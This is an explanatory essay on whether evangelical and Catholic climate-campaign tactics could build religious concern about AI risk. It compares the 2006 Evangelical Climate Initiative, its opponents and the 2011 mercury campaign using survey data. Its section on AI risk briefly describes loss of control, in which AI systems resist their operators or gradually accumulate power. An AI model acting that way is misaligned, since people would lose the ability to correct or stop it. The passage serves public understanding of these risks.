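# Can the methods of Christian climate campaigns mobilize religious concern about AI risk?

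## Creation care, AI risk and what is being compared

Creation care is evangelicals' name for protecting the environment as a duty to God, who made it. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress conversion, the authority of the Bible and active faith. American surveys often report white evangelicals as a separate group. Since the 1990s, evangelical and Catholic campaigners have argued for climate and pollution policy in religious terms. They have talked about harm to the unborn and the poor, put forward scientists who share their audience's faith, and asked church authorities for backing. AI risk, the chance that AI causes serious harm, is a newer worry, and anyone who wants American churches to take it up will be speaking to many of the same people. Whether the climate campaigners' methods would help depends on whether they worked for climate and pollution policy and, if so, how.

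### Creation care and the churches

According to Psalm 24:1, the earth and everything in it belong to God. In Genesis 2:15, God puts the first man in the garden of Eden to work it and look after it. From these verses the National Association of Evangelicals concludes that people are stewards of the earth, not its owners, and that caring for it is part of following Christ. A steward manages someone else's property and has to answer for its condition, so on this view a poisoned river is a failure of duty to God as well as to the neighbors downstream.

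In a case study of one campaign group, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences defines creation care more practically, as preventing activities that harm what God made, including those that contribute to climate change. It adds that the usual climate messages rarely succeed with conservative audiences, whom the religious version is meant to reach.

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) is a coordinating body for denominations, congregations, colleges and charities. The NAE's *Connecting and Representing Evangelicals Since 1942* traces the association's start to a meeting of 147 people in St. Louis. It opened a Washington office a year later. The NAE has never had much power over its members. Its own history describes a movement that would tolerate only a little centralization, and some of the largest conservative denominations stayed out.

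One of those was the Southern Baptist Convention, the biggest Protestant denomination in the country. It had 12.3 million members in 2025, the fewest since 1973, and weekly attendance of about 4.5 million (Smith, 2026, *Southern Baptist Convention continues membership slide but grows in attendance, baptisms*). So the NAE can endorse something without the agreement of the largest single body of American evangelicals.

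The Evangelical Environmental Network (EEN) is a campaigning ministry, not a church. It began in 1993 and released an "Evangelical Declaration on the Care of Creation" in 1994, according to a timeline by Powering a Nation, a journalism project at the University of North Carolina. The EEN's *Who We Are* describes two kinds of work, educating Christians and getting them to speak out on state, national and international policy. The network claims to represent over 5 million "pro-life Christians", meaning Christians who oppose abortion, in a biography of its then president, Mitchell Hescox, that went to Congress with his testimony (Evangelical Environmental Network, 2020).

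Catholics have a chain of command that evangelicals lack. US bishops act together on national questions through the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), and above them is the pope, whose most formal teaching letters are called encyclicals. Francis wrote one on climate change, and Leo XIV (2026) wrote one on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) drew this parallel on the day the Vatican presented the letter. The Vatican already had some familiarity with the subject, because church leaders had been meeting Silicon Valley executives for nearly ten years in a series called the Minerva Dialogues, as the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) recounts.

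### The five parts of the approach

The climate campaigners' approach comes apart into five pieces:

1. A victim the audience already defends, such as an unborn child or a poor family, gives people a reason to care about a danger they might otherwise leave to environmentalists.
2. A doctrine that makes the issue a duty, such as stewardship, turns a policy preference into something a believer owes to God.
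3. A messenger the audience trusts, such as a scientist who belongs to the same kind of church, gets a hearing for facts that listeners would wave away if a stranger brought them.
4. An authority that endorses the cause, such as a pope or the pastors who signed the Evangelical Climate Initiative in 2006, reassures believers that the concern belongs inside their faith.
5. A coalition that lobbies takes the concern to the people who write laws.

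Four of the five appear in *Loving the Least of These*, the climate change report that the NAE published in August 2022. The victims it describes are children who breathe dirty air and poor people whose fishing has failed. It sets out the doctrine early, citing Genesis 2:15 among other verses. The chief author, Dorothy Boorse, is a biology professor at Gordon College, an evangelical school, and the NAE's president, Walter Kim, wrote the introduction. Boorse explained the choice of victim in Christianity Today's *Evangelical Report* (2022), saying that talk of children's health helps evangelicals see climate change as one more problem of the kind they already work on, like hunger or disaster relief. The fifth is lobbying, which a report can't do and which groups like the EEN exist partly to do.

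Ed Brown, who ran creation care conferences for the Lausanne Movement, a worldwide evangelical network, described the first two parts as ways to draw people in. In Christianity Today's *Evangelical Creation Care Expert Shares Lessons Learned from Global Tour* (2022), he said that Scripture reaches people who distrust the politics but know their Bible, and that the American habit of caring for the poor offers another way in. He was speaking from his experience as an organizer and gave no figures for how many people either approach brought in.

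Researchers have a more developed theory of the messenger and the authority. *Muslim religious leaders' views of climate change*, an international survey, collects the reasons why clergy of any faith might move opinion. People take their views partly from their moral values and from what their group regards as normal, and clergy help shape both. Clergy also have a regular audience, money, staff and, in some cases, political influence. They could use these advantages to move opinion, but their record of doing so on climate is not encouraging.

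### What AI risk means

AI risk ranges from a chatbot that harms a child to the extinction of humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written for governments by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (side effects of AI spreading through society). For a comparison with climate campaigning, a simpler division between present harms and loss of control is more useful.

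Present harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing. Criminals use it for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people. Tens of millions of people use AI "companion" apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. As of February 2026, the experts found no effect on overall employment, but they found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. In April, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI mostly hurts privacy and 56% said it mostly hurts job creation.

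Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. The February experts add that there would be no clear path to regaining control. People usually picture a system that resists its operators, perhaps a superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, also includes cases where somebody deliberately releases a highly independent system, or where AI systems gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence without any single moment of takeover.

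Some dangers don't fit either heading very well. Terrorists who built a biological weapon with a chatbot's help could cause a catastrophe on the scale people fear from loss of control, but humans would have been in charge throughout.

The two kinds of risk also differ in their evidence, which matters a lot for anyone borrowing from the climate campaigns. There are documented cases of fraud and fake images, but for risks that depend on future abilities, the February experts had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control, but their evidence was published before December 2025, and the systems have improved a great deal since. A creation care campaigner could point to a child with bad lungs. An AI campaigner can point to people harmed by present systems but not to anyone harmed by a loss of control,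 and if the warnings are right, it would be unwise to wait for such a case.

The doctrine of stewardship, at least, seems to extend easily from climate to AI. Christians for Impact's *AI Risk* (2025), an overview of the problem for Christians choosing careers, starts from the claim that the human ability to make technology is part of God's creation, so stewardship applies to AI as it does to rivers. The overview covers both job losses and superintelligence.

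By late 2026, loss of control over AI had become an ordinary subject of American politics. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. On November 30 the heads of the leading companies asked for limits on their own companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted mandatory risk assessments and government power to block training or releases, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) sets out both sides and notes that Amodei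 had made a similar appeal eleven weeks earlier. Between the two appeals, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new law followed.

### Four measures of success

It is easy to say that a campaign "worked" without saying at what. Four results are worth keeping apart:

- Changed belief: more people accept the claim, for instance that human activity is warming the planet or that AI could escape human control.
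- Higher salience: people rank the issue higher among the problems they care about.
- Action by leaders: clergy and heads of organizations preach, sign, testify or lobby.
- Changed policy: a government passes, blocks or enforces a rule.

One might expect these to arrive in order, with belief first and law last. In practice they come apart all the time.

Belief and salience are the easiest pair to confuse, because polls measure both. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May 2026 in which 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said very urgent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans said government had done too little to regulate AI. But these questions ask about AI alone, so respondents don't have to weigh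 it against other issues. When they do, AI does much worse. A ranking reported by Gizmodo put it 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had climbed more than any other issue over the year. It had already passed climate change and abortion, so climate ranked low too. In July, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that voters wanted candidates to talk about economic issues above all, by a wide margin.

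The strictest test of salience is an open question with no list of issues to choose from. AP-NORC's *2026*, a poll from December 2025, asked people to name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. Among Democrats, 22% named the environment, compared with 5% of Republicans. A person can fully accept climate science and still not think of climate change when asked an open question or, presumably, when voting.

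In *Research shows that a majority of Christian religious leaders accept the reality*, Syropoulos and Sparkman drew on a national survey of 1,600 American religious leaders and found that nearly 90% of the Christian ones accept that humans are changing the climate. Boston College's breakdown shows that this total includes 60% who see a major human role and 30% who see only a minor one. Even so, about half had never raised the subject with their congregations, and only a quarter had mentioned it more than once or twice. (The survey may be older than the article suggests. The article dates the data to 2023 and 2024, but *Climate change beliefs among Christian religious leaders and their congregations* (2025), from ICPSR, the archive that distributes the survey, gives 2019–2020.) Churchgoers take this silence to mean that their leaders don't believe in climate change, and then hesitate to bring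 it up themselves. Brown, the conference organizer, gave one likely reason for the leaders' silence, which is that pastors who know the science may have skeptics in their congregations and could lose their jobs.

The reverse also happens, when leaders act and their members' views don't change. The NAE published an earlier version of its climate report in 2011. In January 2022, Pew found that 54% of white evangelicals thought human activity contributed a great deal or some to climate change, the lowest figure of any religious group in the survey, compared with 73% of white Catholics. This doesn't show that the 2011 report failed, because nobody knows what the figure would have been without it. Similarly, a rise in concern after a campaign is evidence that the campaign worked only if there is some comparison, such as a similar group that never heard the message.

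Policy depends on a different set of people. When the AI company heads asked for regulation, they had money, fame and, if the polls are right, the support of most of the public, but eleven weeks later they had no law. A small group can also win with very little public support. In the 1940s the big radio networks stopped selling airtime to religious broadcasters, which threatened evangelical preachers in particular. The NAE set up an association of broadcasters in 1944 to fight the policy, and the networks eventually gave in. These were company rules, not laws, but the campaigners needed to persuade only a few executives, and the wider public probably didn't give the matter much thought. A religious coalition could win a clause in an AI bill in much the same way, even if most churchgoers never heard of it.

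## What Christian climate campaigns achieved and who opposed them

In 2006 the EEN tried to win a federal climate law with the help of 86 prominent evangelicals. Its campaign, the Evangelical Climate Initiative (ECI), is the closest thing to a full trial of the climate campaigners' approach because it had all five parts. Twenty years later, Congress still hasn't passed the kind of law the signers wanted, and evangelicals are still the religious group least likely to think that people are warming the planet. The campaign may still have done some good, but any benefit is hard to find.

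### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

The EEN released the ECI's statement, "Climate Change: An Evangelical Call to Action", in Washington on February 8, 2006. The signers made four claims: that human activity is changing the climate, that the consequences will be serious and will hit the poor hardest, that Christian morality demands a response, and that governments, businesses, churches and individuals must act now. They warned that millions of people could die this century. They also took care to sound like evangelicals, declaring their pride in evangelicals' long commitment to the sanctity of human life in the preamble, which *Faith-based statements on Climate Change* reprints.

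They asked for a federal law to cut carbon dioxide emissions across the economy through a market method such as cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. They endorsed no particular bill. But supporters began the launch day at breakfast with Senator Joe Lieberman, co-sponsor of a cap-and-trade bill that had died in the Senate, according to Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006).

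The signers included Rick Warren, the megachurch pastor who wrote the best seller *The Purpose-Driven Life*, and the American heads of World Vision and the Salvation Army. Resilience's *Evangelical leaders join global warming initiative* (2006) reported that the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges also signed. The NAE itself did not join, but a source told Christianity Today that 34 signers sat on its board or executive committee.

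Much of the money came from outside the churches. The National Religious Partnership for the Environment, an interfaith group, gave $500,000 for advertising, and Jim Ball, the EEN's director, also named the Hewlett Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Pew Charitable Trusts as donors. Bean and Teles (2015), in *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change*, explain what the donors wanted. Environmental groups hoped that the next president would sign a climate law, and they needed Republican votes because some Democrats from coal states were sure to defect. So they looked for allies whom Republicans wouldn't dismiss, and settled on business leaders and evangelicals. (Hewlett also paid for the project that published Bean and Teles's study. They were hard on the ECI anyway.)

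Ball had some reason for optimism. In October 2005 the EEN had paid for a poll of 1,000 born-again or evangelical Protestants. About three-quarters supported environmental causes such as reducing global warming, though only a quarter did so strongly. Even among political conservatives in the poll, 49% agreed that people were causing the problem and should deal with it immediately. Ball predicted that once evangelicals believed warming was happening, the other numbers would "shoot right up".

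In June 2009 the House passed Waxman-Markey, a cap-and-trade bill and the first climate bill to pass either chamber. Eight Republicans voted for it, seven of them among the most liberal in their party, so evangelical support doesn't seem to have won over many conservatives. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican who had called for a Senate bill, announced in the summer of 2010 that the science no longer persuaded him, and the Senate effort failed in July. By then it faced many other obstacles, including a Tea Party movement that threatened to unseat Republicans who cooperated with President Obama. It would be unfair to blame the ECI alone for the defeat, since big companies and environmental groups were on the same side.

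### The campaign against the ECI

Opposition began before the launch. In June 2004, the EEN, the NAE and *Christianity Today* gathered evangelical leaders at a conference in Sandy Cove, where they agreed to seek a consensus on climate change within a year. Leaders of the Christian Right, the loose network of groups that has worked to unite evangelicals behind conservative politics, heard that an NAE statement might be coming. In January 2006, 22 evangelical leaders wrote to the NAE's president, asking that the NAE take no official position because evangelicals disagreed about the cause, the severity and the solutions. The signers included James Dobson, the founder of the radio ministry Focus on the Family; Charles Colson of Prison Fellowship; and Richard Land, who ran the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy office. According to Bean and Teles, opponents also telephoned the heads of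 the NAE's member denominations.

The opposition had a quick effect. Richard Cizik, the NAE's chief lobbyist, had supported the climate cause since a 2002 conference in Oxford and had signed the ECI statement. His name was removed before the launch, he said, "to display an accommodating spirit" toward people who still doubted the science.

Cizik kept speaking about climate change, though, and in March 2007 Dobson, Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council and 23 others wrote to the NAE's board. They argued that the board should encourage him to resign if it couldn't trust him to represent evangelicals on the environment. Christianity Today's *Dobson, Others Seek Ouster of NAE Vice President* (2007) noted that none of the signers belonged to the NAE. The signers objected to the subject itself as well as to his views on it. According to Christianity Today's *Climate Change Is Here to Stay*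 (2007), they accused Cizik and others of using global warming to shift attention from "the great moral issues of our time". Baptist News Global's *NAE board declines to repriment Cizik for global warming campaign* (2007) reported that the board met a week later and declined to reprimand him.

Cizik resigned in December 2008, eight days after telling a National Public Radio interviewer that he was "shifting" on gay marriage and now believed in civil unions. Christianity Today's *Richard Cizik Resigns from the National Association of Evangelicals* (2008) suggests that these remarks, more than the climate fight, led to his resignation. Leith Anderson, by then the NAE's president and himself an ECI signer, explained that the complaints in 2007 had come from outsiders, whereas this time the NAE's own members were upset. The climate fight had probably already lost Cizik some goodwill, since Colson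 called him a "polarizing figure" who had been drifting from the mainstream for some time, but Bean and Teles go too far when they come close to blaming it for his departure. Anderson also mentioned that the NAE had no specific position on global warming or emissions, which was what the 22 leaders had asked for in their letter nearly three years earlier.

Something similar happened in March 2008, when a young writer, Jonathan Merritt, published a Southern Baptist declaration on climate signed by the denomination's president. Just before the launch, Merritt says, a researcher at Land's office called to warn him that Land would email every Southern Baptist to challenge Merritt's right to speak for them.

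Christian Right leaders went to so much trouble partly because of their political allies. Barrett Duke, Land's policy director, told Bean and Teles that economic conservatives worried about Cizik even more than religious conservatives did. Evangelicals had been partners in the Republican coalition since the 1970s, and its other members included the oil and coal industries, for which a carbon limit would be very expensive. These allies expected the Christian Right to control dissent among evangelicals. Its leaders also had to defend their claim to speak for evangelicals. Robin Veldman, a religious studies scholar, told Crews (2019), in *Climate Skepticism and Evangelical Politics*, that reporters had begun to treat the ECI as evidence that the Christian Right was losing control of the movement. She said the Christian Right's leaders hadn't particularly wanted to talk about climate, but the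 publicity forced them to.

### The Cornwall Alliance and its arguments

The opponents' arguments came largely from Calvin Beisner, a theology professor who had been criticizing left-leaning evangelicals since the 1980s, mainly over economics. He thought free markets did more for the poor than government programs did. In 2000 the Acton Institute, a religious think tank that favors free markets, collected 1,500 signatures for the Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship. Its signers held that people should exercise dominion over the earth and that free markets protect it best. In 2005 Beisner started a small network with help from the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow, a group that fights environmental regulation. He soon renamed the network the Cornwall Alliance.

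The alliance and its supporters cited the cost to the poor, doubts about the science, and distrust of environmentalists. All three arguments came up at a Senate hearing in June 2007, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *An Examination of the Views of Religious Organizations Regarding Global Warming* (2011).

The ECI's opponents argued that limits on carbon would hurt the poor, the same people the ECI had presented as victims of climate change. Such limits make energy more expensive, and poor households spend a larger share of their income on it. Senator Christopher Bond of Missouri told the hearing that families well below the poverty line spent as much as 19% of their income on utilities, while families earning over $50,000 spent 4% on energy. In a letter to Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, Duke warned that people would suffer more disease and die younger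 if climate policies made it harder to bring electricity to poor countries. The committee's chair, Barbara Boxer, replied that floods and storms hurt the poor most, and that Congress could help them with their heating bills.

The doubts about the science were weaker. Beisner's network sponsored a talk by Roy Spencer, a climatologist who disputed that man-made warming was dangerous. Beisner himself suggested to Duke that the data had problems and that the sun might be responsible. Almost all climate scientists disagree, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*.

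Many opponents also saw environmentalism as a rival faith. The preacher Jerry Falwell had urged believers not to let "earthism" worshippers fool them. Inhofe ended his opening statement at the hearing with Romans 1:25, about people who worship creation instead of God. In 2010 the Cornwall Alliance and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, produced a video and church materials called "Resisting the Green Dragon" to help congregations protect their children from radical environmentalism. The ECI's donors made this attack easier. The hearing record includes a Baptist Press article headlined "Pro-Abortion Foundation Aided Evangelical Climate Effort".

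Peter Illyn, an evangelical pastor and environmental organizer, told Bean and Teles that the opponents didn't need to win any of these arguments; they only needed a public debate. A busy pastor who hears two experts disagree will decide that sorting it out isn't his job and do something uncontroversial instead, like digging a well in Africa. A campaign about loss of control of AI would face the same problem, because well-known AI researchers disagree about it in public.

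### Why the signatures didn't hold

Bean and Teles distinguish convening power, the ability to bring leaders together through a shared identity, from mobilized power, a base of supporters who want something badly enough to fight for it. The ECI had only convening power. Its signers included pastors with enormous congregations, but none of those pastors publicly criticized Dobson for attacking Cizik. When the scholar Katharine Wilkinson interviewed signers, few were willing to give the cause much more than their names. Andy Crouch, an editor at *Christianity Today*, described himself as part of the "shimmering penumbra of signatures".

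The signers had reason to be careful because their own members often disagreed with them. Joel Hunter, one of the best-known signers, led a Florida church of more than 20,000 people. The assistant pastor who ran its creation care work avoided mentioning climate change so as not to put people off. The EEN had expected the leaders' views to "trickle down", but Alexis Chase, an Episcopal priest who worked with evangelical churches in Georgia on saving energy, never saw this happen. Ball said the EEN had always wanted to build a base in local churches, which he thought would take three to five years, but most foundations preferred to pay for a campaign on a particular bill.

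Bean and Teles conclude that donors should have spent years organizing in congregations and Christian colleges. That's plausible, but they reached this conclusion after the campaign had failed, and they have no example of such organizing working on an issue that the Republican coalition cared about as much as climate change.

### What happened to opinion

Danielsen (2013), in *Fracturing Over Creation Care?*, analyzed the contents of three evangelical magazines, *Christianity Today*, *Sojourners* and *World*, from 1984 to 2010. Over time, the magazines paid more attention to the environment, moderates moved left, and the discussion became more polarized. This is good evidence only about the people who write and edit evangelical magazines.

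The longest series of surveys on ordinary Christians' environmental views comes from Gallup. *The Greening of Christianity?* (Konisky, 2017) used Gallup's surveys from 1990, 1991, 1999 and every year from 2005 to 2015 to compare Christians with atheists, agnostics and people of no religion, controlling for political beliefs and demographics. The likelihood that a Christian expressed a great deal of concern about climate change fell by about a third between 1990 and 2015, Newswise reported. Konisky wrote in The Daily Climate's *Has there been a “greening” of Christianity?* that Protestants and Catholics alike became less worried, regardless of how often they went to church. *Are Christians becoming more 'green'?* (2013) describes a separate study, led by Michigan State University, which also found that ordinary Christians had not become greener.

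In Scientific American's *Christianity Is Not Getting Greener*, Konisky cautioned that Gallup hadn't asked detailed questions about denomination and that he couldn't explain the decline. His study shows that Christians did not broadly become more concerned about the environment while the EEN was campaigning, but it doesn't isolate evangelicals, and its data end in the year of Pope Francis's climate encyclical.

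More recent surveys do separate evangelicals. PRRI's *The Faith Factor in Climate Change* gives these figures for 2023:

| Group | Believe climate change is mostly human-caused |
|---|---|
| Religiously unaffiliated | 76% |
| Hispanic Catholics | 76% |
| Jewish Americans | 67% |
| Hispanic Protestants | 61% |
| Black Protestants | 59% |
| White Catholics | 56% |
| White mainline Protestants | 54% |
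| Latter-day Saints | 48% |
| White evangelical Protestants | 31% |
| All Americans | 61% |

Pew's numbers are lower. *Religion and views on the environment* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025), based on a survey of 36,908 adults between July 2023 and March 2024, puts evangelicals of all races at 28% and the whole country at 48%. Much of the difference probably comes from people who aren't sure. They made up a fifth of Pew's respondents, according to Branch's *Majorities in all religious groups acknowledge Earth is warming, new survey shows*, while PRRI's three answers cover nearly everybody. Both figures for evangelicals are well below the 54% of white evangelicals in Pew's January 2022 survey, because that survey let people choose "some" human contribution. The national figure was 48% again in March 2026 and has barely changed in a decade.

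This evidence isn't a proper before-and-after test of the ECI, because the 2005 poll bundled several claims into one question and Pew doesn't appear to have asked about climate change in the 2007 and 2014 editions of its big religion survey. But Ball's prediction that evangelical opinion would shoot up was wrong, however the evidence is read.

Smith and colleagues also found that 91% of evangelicals agreed that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the earth, but only 44% thought stricter environmental laws were worth the cost. This is awkward for the campaigners, because the doctrine of stewardship hardly needed promoting. Most evangelicals already held it, and many of them didn't think it required them to support such laws.

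### Religion or party

Most of the gap between evangelicals and other Americans is a gap between Republicans and Democrats. Alper (2022), in *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment*, surveyed 10,156 adults that April. These are the shares who called climate change an extremely or very serious problem:

| Group | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
|---|---|---|
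| Evangelical Protestants | 17% | 78% |
| No religion | 34% | 86% |
| Everyone | 25% | 83% |

Evangelical Democrats' views on climate change are much closer to those of Democrats with no religion than to those of evangelical Republicans. Alper estimated how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same, including age, education, race and income. Being a Republican rather than a Democrat lowered the chance of calling climate change very serious by 54 percentage points. Being an evangelical rather than religiously unaffiliated lowered it by 5 points, and having high rather than low religious commitment lowered it by 10.

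Religion may matter more than it appears to in Alper's analysis, because holding party constant also removes any influence that religion has through party. If a radio preacher persuades a listener that good Christians vote Republican, and she then adopts the party's view of climate change, Alper's method attributes the whole effect to party. Influence can also run from politics to religion, since people sometimes choose a church that suits their politics.

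Veldman did fieldwork among evangelicals in Georgia in 2011 and 2012 and found that they accepted mainstream science on most subjects, with evolution the main exception. She doesn't think the Bible offers much support for climate skepticism. In *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, she argues that leaders and commentators of the Christian Right taught it to evangelicals as the biblical view between 2006 and 2015. On Christian radio and television, they questioned the science and hinted that environmentalists were hostile to Christianity, though they seldom called anyone a heretic. Their listeners often heard the same doubts from secular conservative media. A review of the book in Reading Religion describes an "embattled mentality" among the people Veldman met, who felt that secular forces, including environmentalists, were undermining Christianity. Doubting climate change was a way for them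 to show their loyalty to the Christian side.

Christian broadcasting can't fully explain the decline, which went well beyond evangelicals. Konisky found it among Catholics too. Research cited by Bean and Teles shows that the share of all self-described conservatives who believed that warming had begun fell from about half to 30% between 2007 and 2010. Evangelicals were probably moving with the rest of the right, and their own preachers pushed them further.

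### A scorecard

On the four measures, the campaigns did about as follows:

- Changed belief: there was no visible gain among ordinary evangelicals. None of the people Veldman met in Georgia even brought up the ECI.
- Higher salience: it stayed low. In Alper's survey, 34% of evangelicals gave the world's "much bigger problems" as a reason for not taking climate change seriously, more than twice the 15% who said it wasn't happening. Among regular churchgoers of all kinds, only 8% heard much about it in sermons.
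- Action by leaders: this was the clearest success, though a shallow one. How far it reached local clergy is unclear. Nearly 90% of Christian leaders accept human-caused climate change in Syropoulos and Sparkman's study, yet there is also Religion Unplugged's *Evangelical Clergy Largely Reject Human-Caused Climate Change*, apparently from the same survey. The disagreement is probably about whether to count clergy who see only a minor human role.
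- Changed policy: the federal law failed, and Washington has since reversed many older climate policies as well, as Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported. Smaller fights went better. Evangelicals got wide credit for helping to save the Endangered Species Act in 1996, though they may not have changed any votes. In Georgia, members of five Southern Baptist churches telephoned their local electric cooperative about three planned coal plants, and two of the plants never went ahead, partly because of the calls. The EEN's campaign against mercury pollution also had a narrower target and deserves separate judgment.

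Defenders of the campaigns can reply that opinion would have been worse without them. Grist concedes that the ECI didn't break the link between evangelicals and Republicans who deny climate change, but maintains that "new ways of thinking have taken root". Alper's survey offers some support for this. Among churchgoers who heard at least something about climate change in sermons, 68% thought it very serious, compared with 38% of those who heard little or nothing. But Alper points out that people may choose congregations that already agree with them, or remember the sermons that interest them. The ECI may also have made things worse. Beisner's allies had been mostly inactive until the EEN began talking about climate change, and the skeptical broadcasts were partly a response to the ECI's publicity. But a big climate bill would surely have provoked the energy industry anyway, so nobody can say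 which effect was larger.

In Religion News Service's *For Christians, the green revolution is stalling and politics may be why* (2018), some defenders blame the wording of the polls. They suggest that the words "climate change" provoke a political reaction, and that evangelicals might respond better to "creation care". The finding that 91% accept a duty to the earth gives this view some support. But Pew's question about environmental laws didn't mention the climate, and most evangelicals still rejected the laws.

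Others hope young people will shift opinion. Young Evangelicals for Climate Action petitioned the National Association of Evangelicals in 2015 to adopt environmental principles that evangelicals abroad had already accepted, according to an article on e-mc2.gr. But *Green for God*, a study of religion and support for environmental spending, found that opinion had changed because people of all ages shifted their views together, not because younger generations replaced older ones. If that holds, waiting for younger generations to replace older skeptics won't change opinion much.

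The contrast with other countries is stronger. Jim Stump of BioLogos, a Christian science organization, writes in Christianity Today's *Creation Waits in Eager Expectation* (2023) that he met Christians from many countries at the UN climate summit in Dubai, but hardly anyone representing American churches. A church leader from the Pacific islands, where 90% of people are Christian, asked him whether the islanders' lives were worth less than Americans' comfort. These are only one man's impressions of a conference, but they fit Veldman's view that the political entanglement of evangelicals is fairly peculiar to the United States.

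## Harm to the unborn and to children

In 2011 the EEN campaigned for a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was writing to cut mercury emissions from coal-fired power plants. Mercury reaches the fetus and damages developing brains. A frame is the choice of which harm, victim and value a message puts first, and the network used a pro-life frame, which presented the rule as protection of unborn life. Unlike the climate bill of 2009, the mercury rule survived. The frame helped, but probably not much.

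### From the power plant to the womb

Burning coal releases traces of mercury into the air. The mercury falls into lakes and rivers, where some of it turns into methylmercury, a highly toxic form that builds up as bigger fish eat smaller ones. Concentrations in fish can reach 10 million to 100 million times those in the water. When a pregnant woman eats the fish, the methylmercury crosses the placenta and reaches the fetus's brain, which doesn't yet have its full protective barrier. Hescox (2020) told a House subcommittee in *The Testimony of the Rev. Mitchell C. Hescox* that a fetus can't excrete mercury and that umbilical cord blood contains about twice as much as the mother's blood. The damage shows up later as a lower IQ or trouble with memory, language and attention.

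This chain suited a campaign. Doctors already told pregnant women to limit fish, as Hescox (2012), in *Pro-Life, Ensuring the Quality of Life*, pointed out, so the danger needed little explaining. There was also an obvious culprit, because coal plants produced about half of the country's mercury emissions. (Half of the emissions isn't half of the mercury in a baby, since some of that comes from abroad and some from nature. The ads didn't go into this.)

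The EPA proposed its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in March 2011 and finalized them that December. The standards required power plants to cut mercury emissions by about 90%, which the agency estimated would cost $9.6 billion a year. Congress had given the EPA authority over these emissions in 1990, so supporters didn't need a new law and only had to keep Congress from blocking the rule, a much easier job than the one the ECI had taken on.

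### What the network did

The Environmental Defense Fund, a secular group, used a fetus in mercury ads before the EEN did. Roll Call's *Environment Groups Firing Back* (2011) describes the group's television spots from that March, which showed a sonogram and told voters how their representative had voted on mercury. The EEN made the same case from a Christian, anti-abortion position. More than 100 evangelical leaders signed its "Evangelical Call to Stop the Mercury Poisoning of the Unborn". The version that the NAE published quotes Psalm 139, in which God knits a child together in the womb, and states that every person has equal value from conception.

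In September 2011, campaigners delivered letters to the anti-abortion caucus in Congress, and the EEN bought a week of radio ads in Kentucky, Michigan and Texas. The ads targeted Ed Whitfield, Fred Upton and Joe Barton, Republican congressmen who were trying to block the rule. Southwest Virginia's *Ad Campaign Targets Pro-Life Members For Policies Harming The Unborn* (2011) reprints the Kentucky script, in which Tracey Bianchi, a pastor and mother, asks listeners to tell Whitfield that "being pro-life means protecting the unborn from mercury pollution."

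Later that year the network turned to the Senate, with television ads, more radio ads and billboards that showed an unborn child. Mongabay put the budget at $250,000 for television and radio in eight states. WORLD's *Terminology fight* gives $150,000 for radio and billboards in seven states, so the two figures may cover different parts of the campaign. Bianchi read nearly the same speech everywhere, inserting the local senator's name. The EPA administrator, Lisa Jackson, announced the final rule on December 21. Hescox stood beside her, according to *Greens Target Pro-Life Evangelicals with EPA Propaganda Blitz* (Jasper 2011), a hostile account.

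Hescox testified to a House subcommittee on February 8, 2012. He told stories about poor families who fish for food, including a man on the Chicago River who took a contaminated fish home after an EEN staff member had warned him. He also addressed the cost to the poor, the argument that had hurt the ECI. He said that the average electric bill would rise by $3 to $4 a month and that the EPA expected $5 to $9 in benefits for every dollar spent.

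The Catholic bishops campaigned too, writing to the EPA in June 2011. In USCCB's *Bishops Welcome New Mercury and Air Toxics Standards to Protect Human Life*, Bishop Stephen Blaire praised the final rule for protecting "unborn babies and young children". In May 2012, Blaire and Hescox signed a letter to senators, USCCB's *Support EPA Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2012), with NAE president Leith Anderson and several Jewish and Protestant leaders.

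Anderson's signature was a gain because he signed this letter as head of the NAE, while he had backed the ECI only as an individual. The divided organization evidently found it easier to agree on opposing a poison that reaches babies than on supporting a carbon limit.

### How the senators voted

Senator Inhofe, who had also opposed the ECI, introduced a resolution to cancel the rule. On June 20, 2012 the Senate rejected it by 53 votes to 46. The EEN's television ads had been aimed at eight senators, whom The Christian Post's *'God' Calls Pro-Life Evangelicals to Combat Mercury Pollution* lists by name. Seven of them voted to keep the rule. This table sorts the roll call in NRDC's *Meet the Senators Who Voted Themselves Into the Mercury & Toxic Air* by whether a senator was on that list:

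| Senators | Voted to keep the rule | Voted to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
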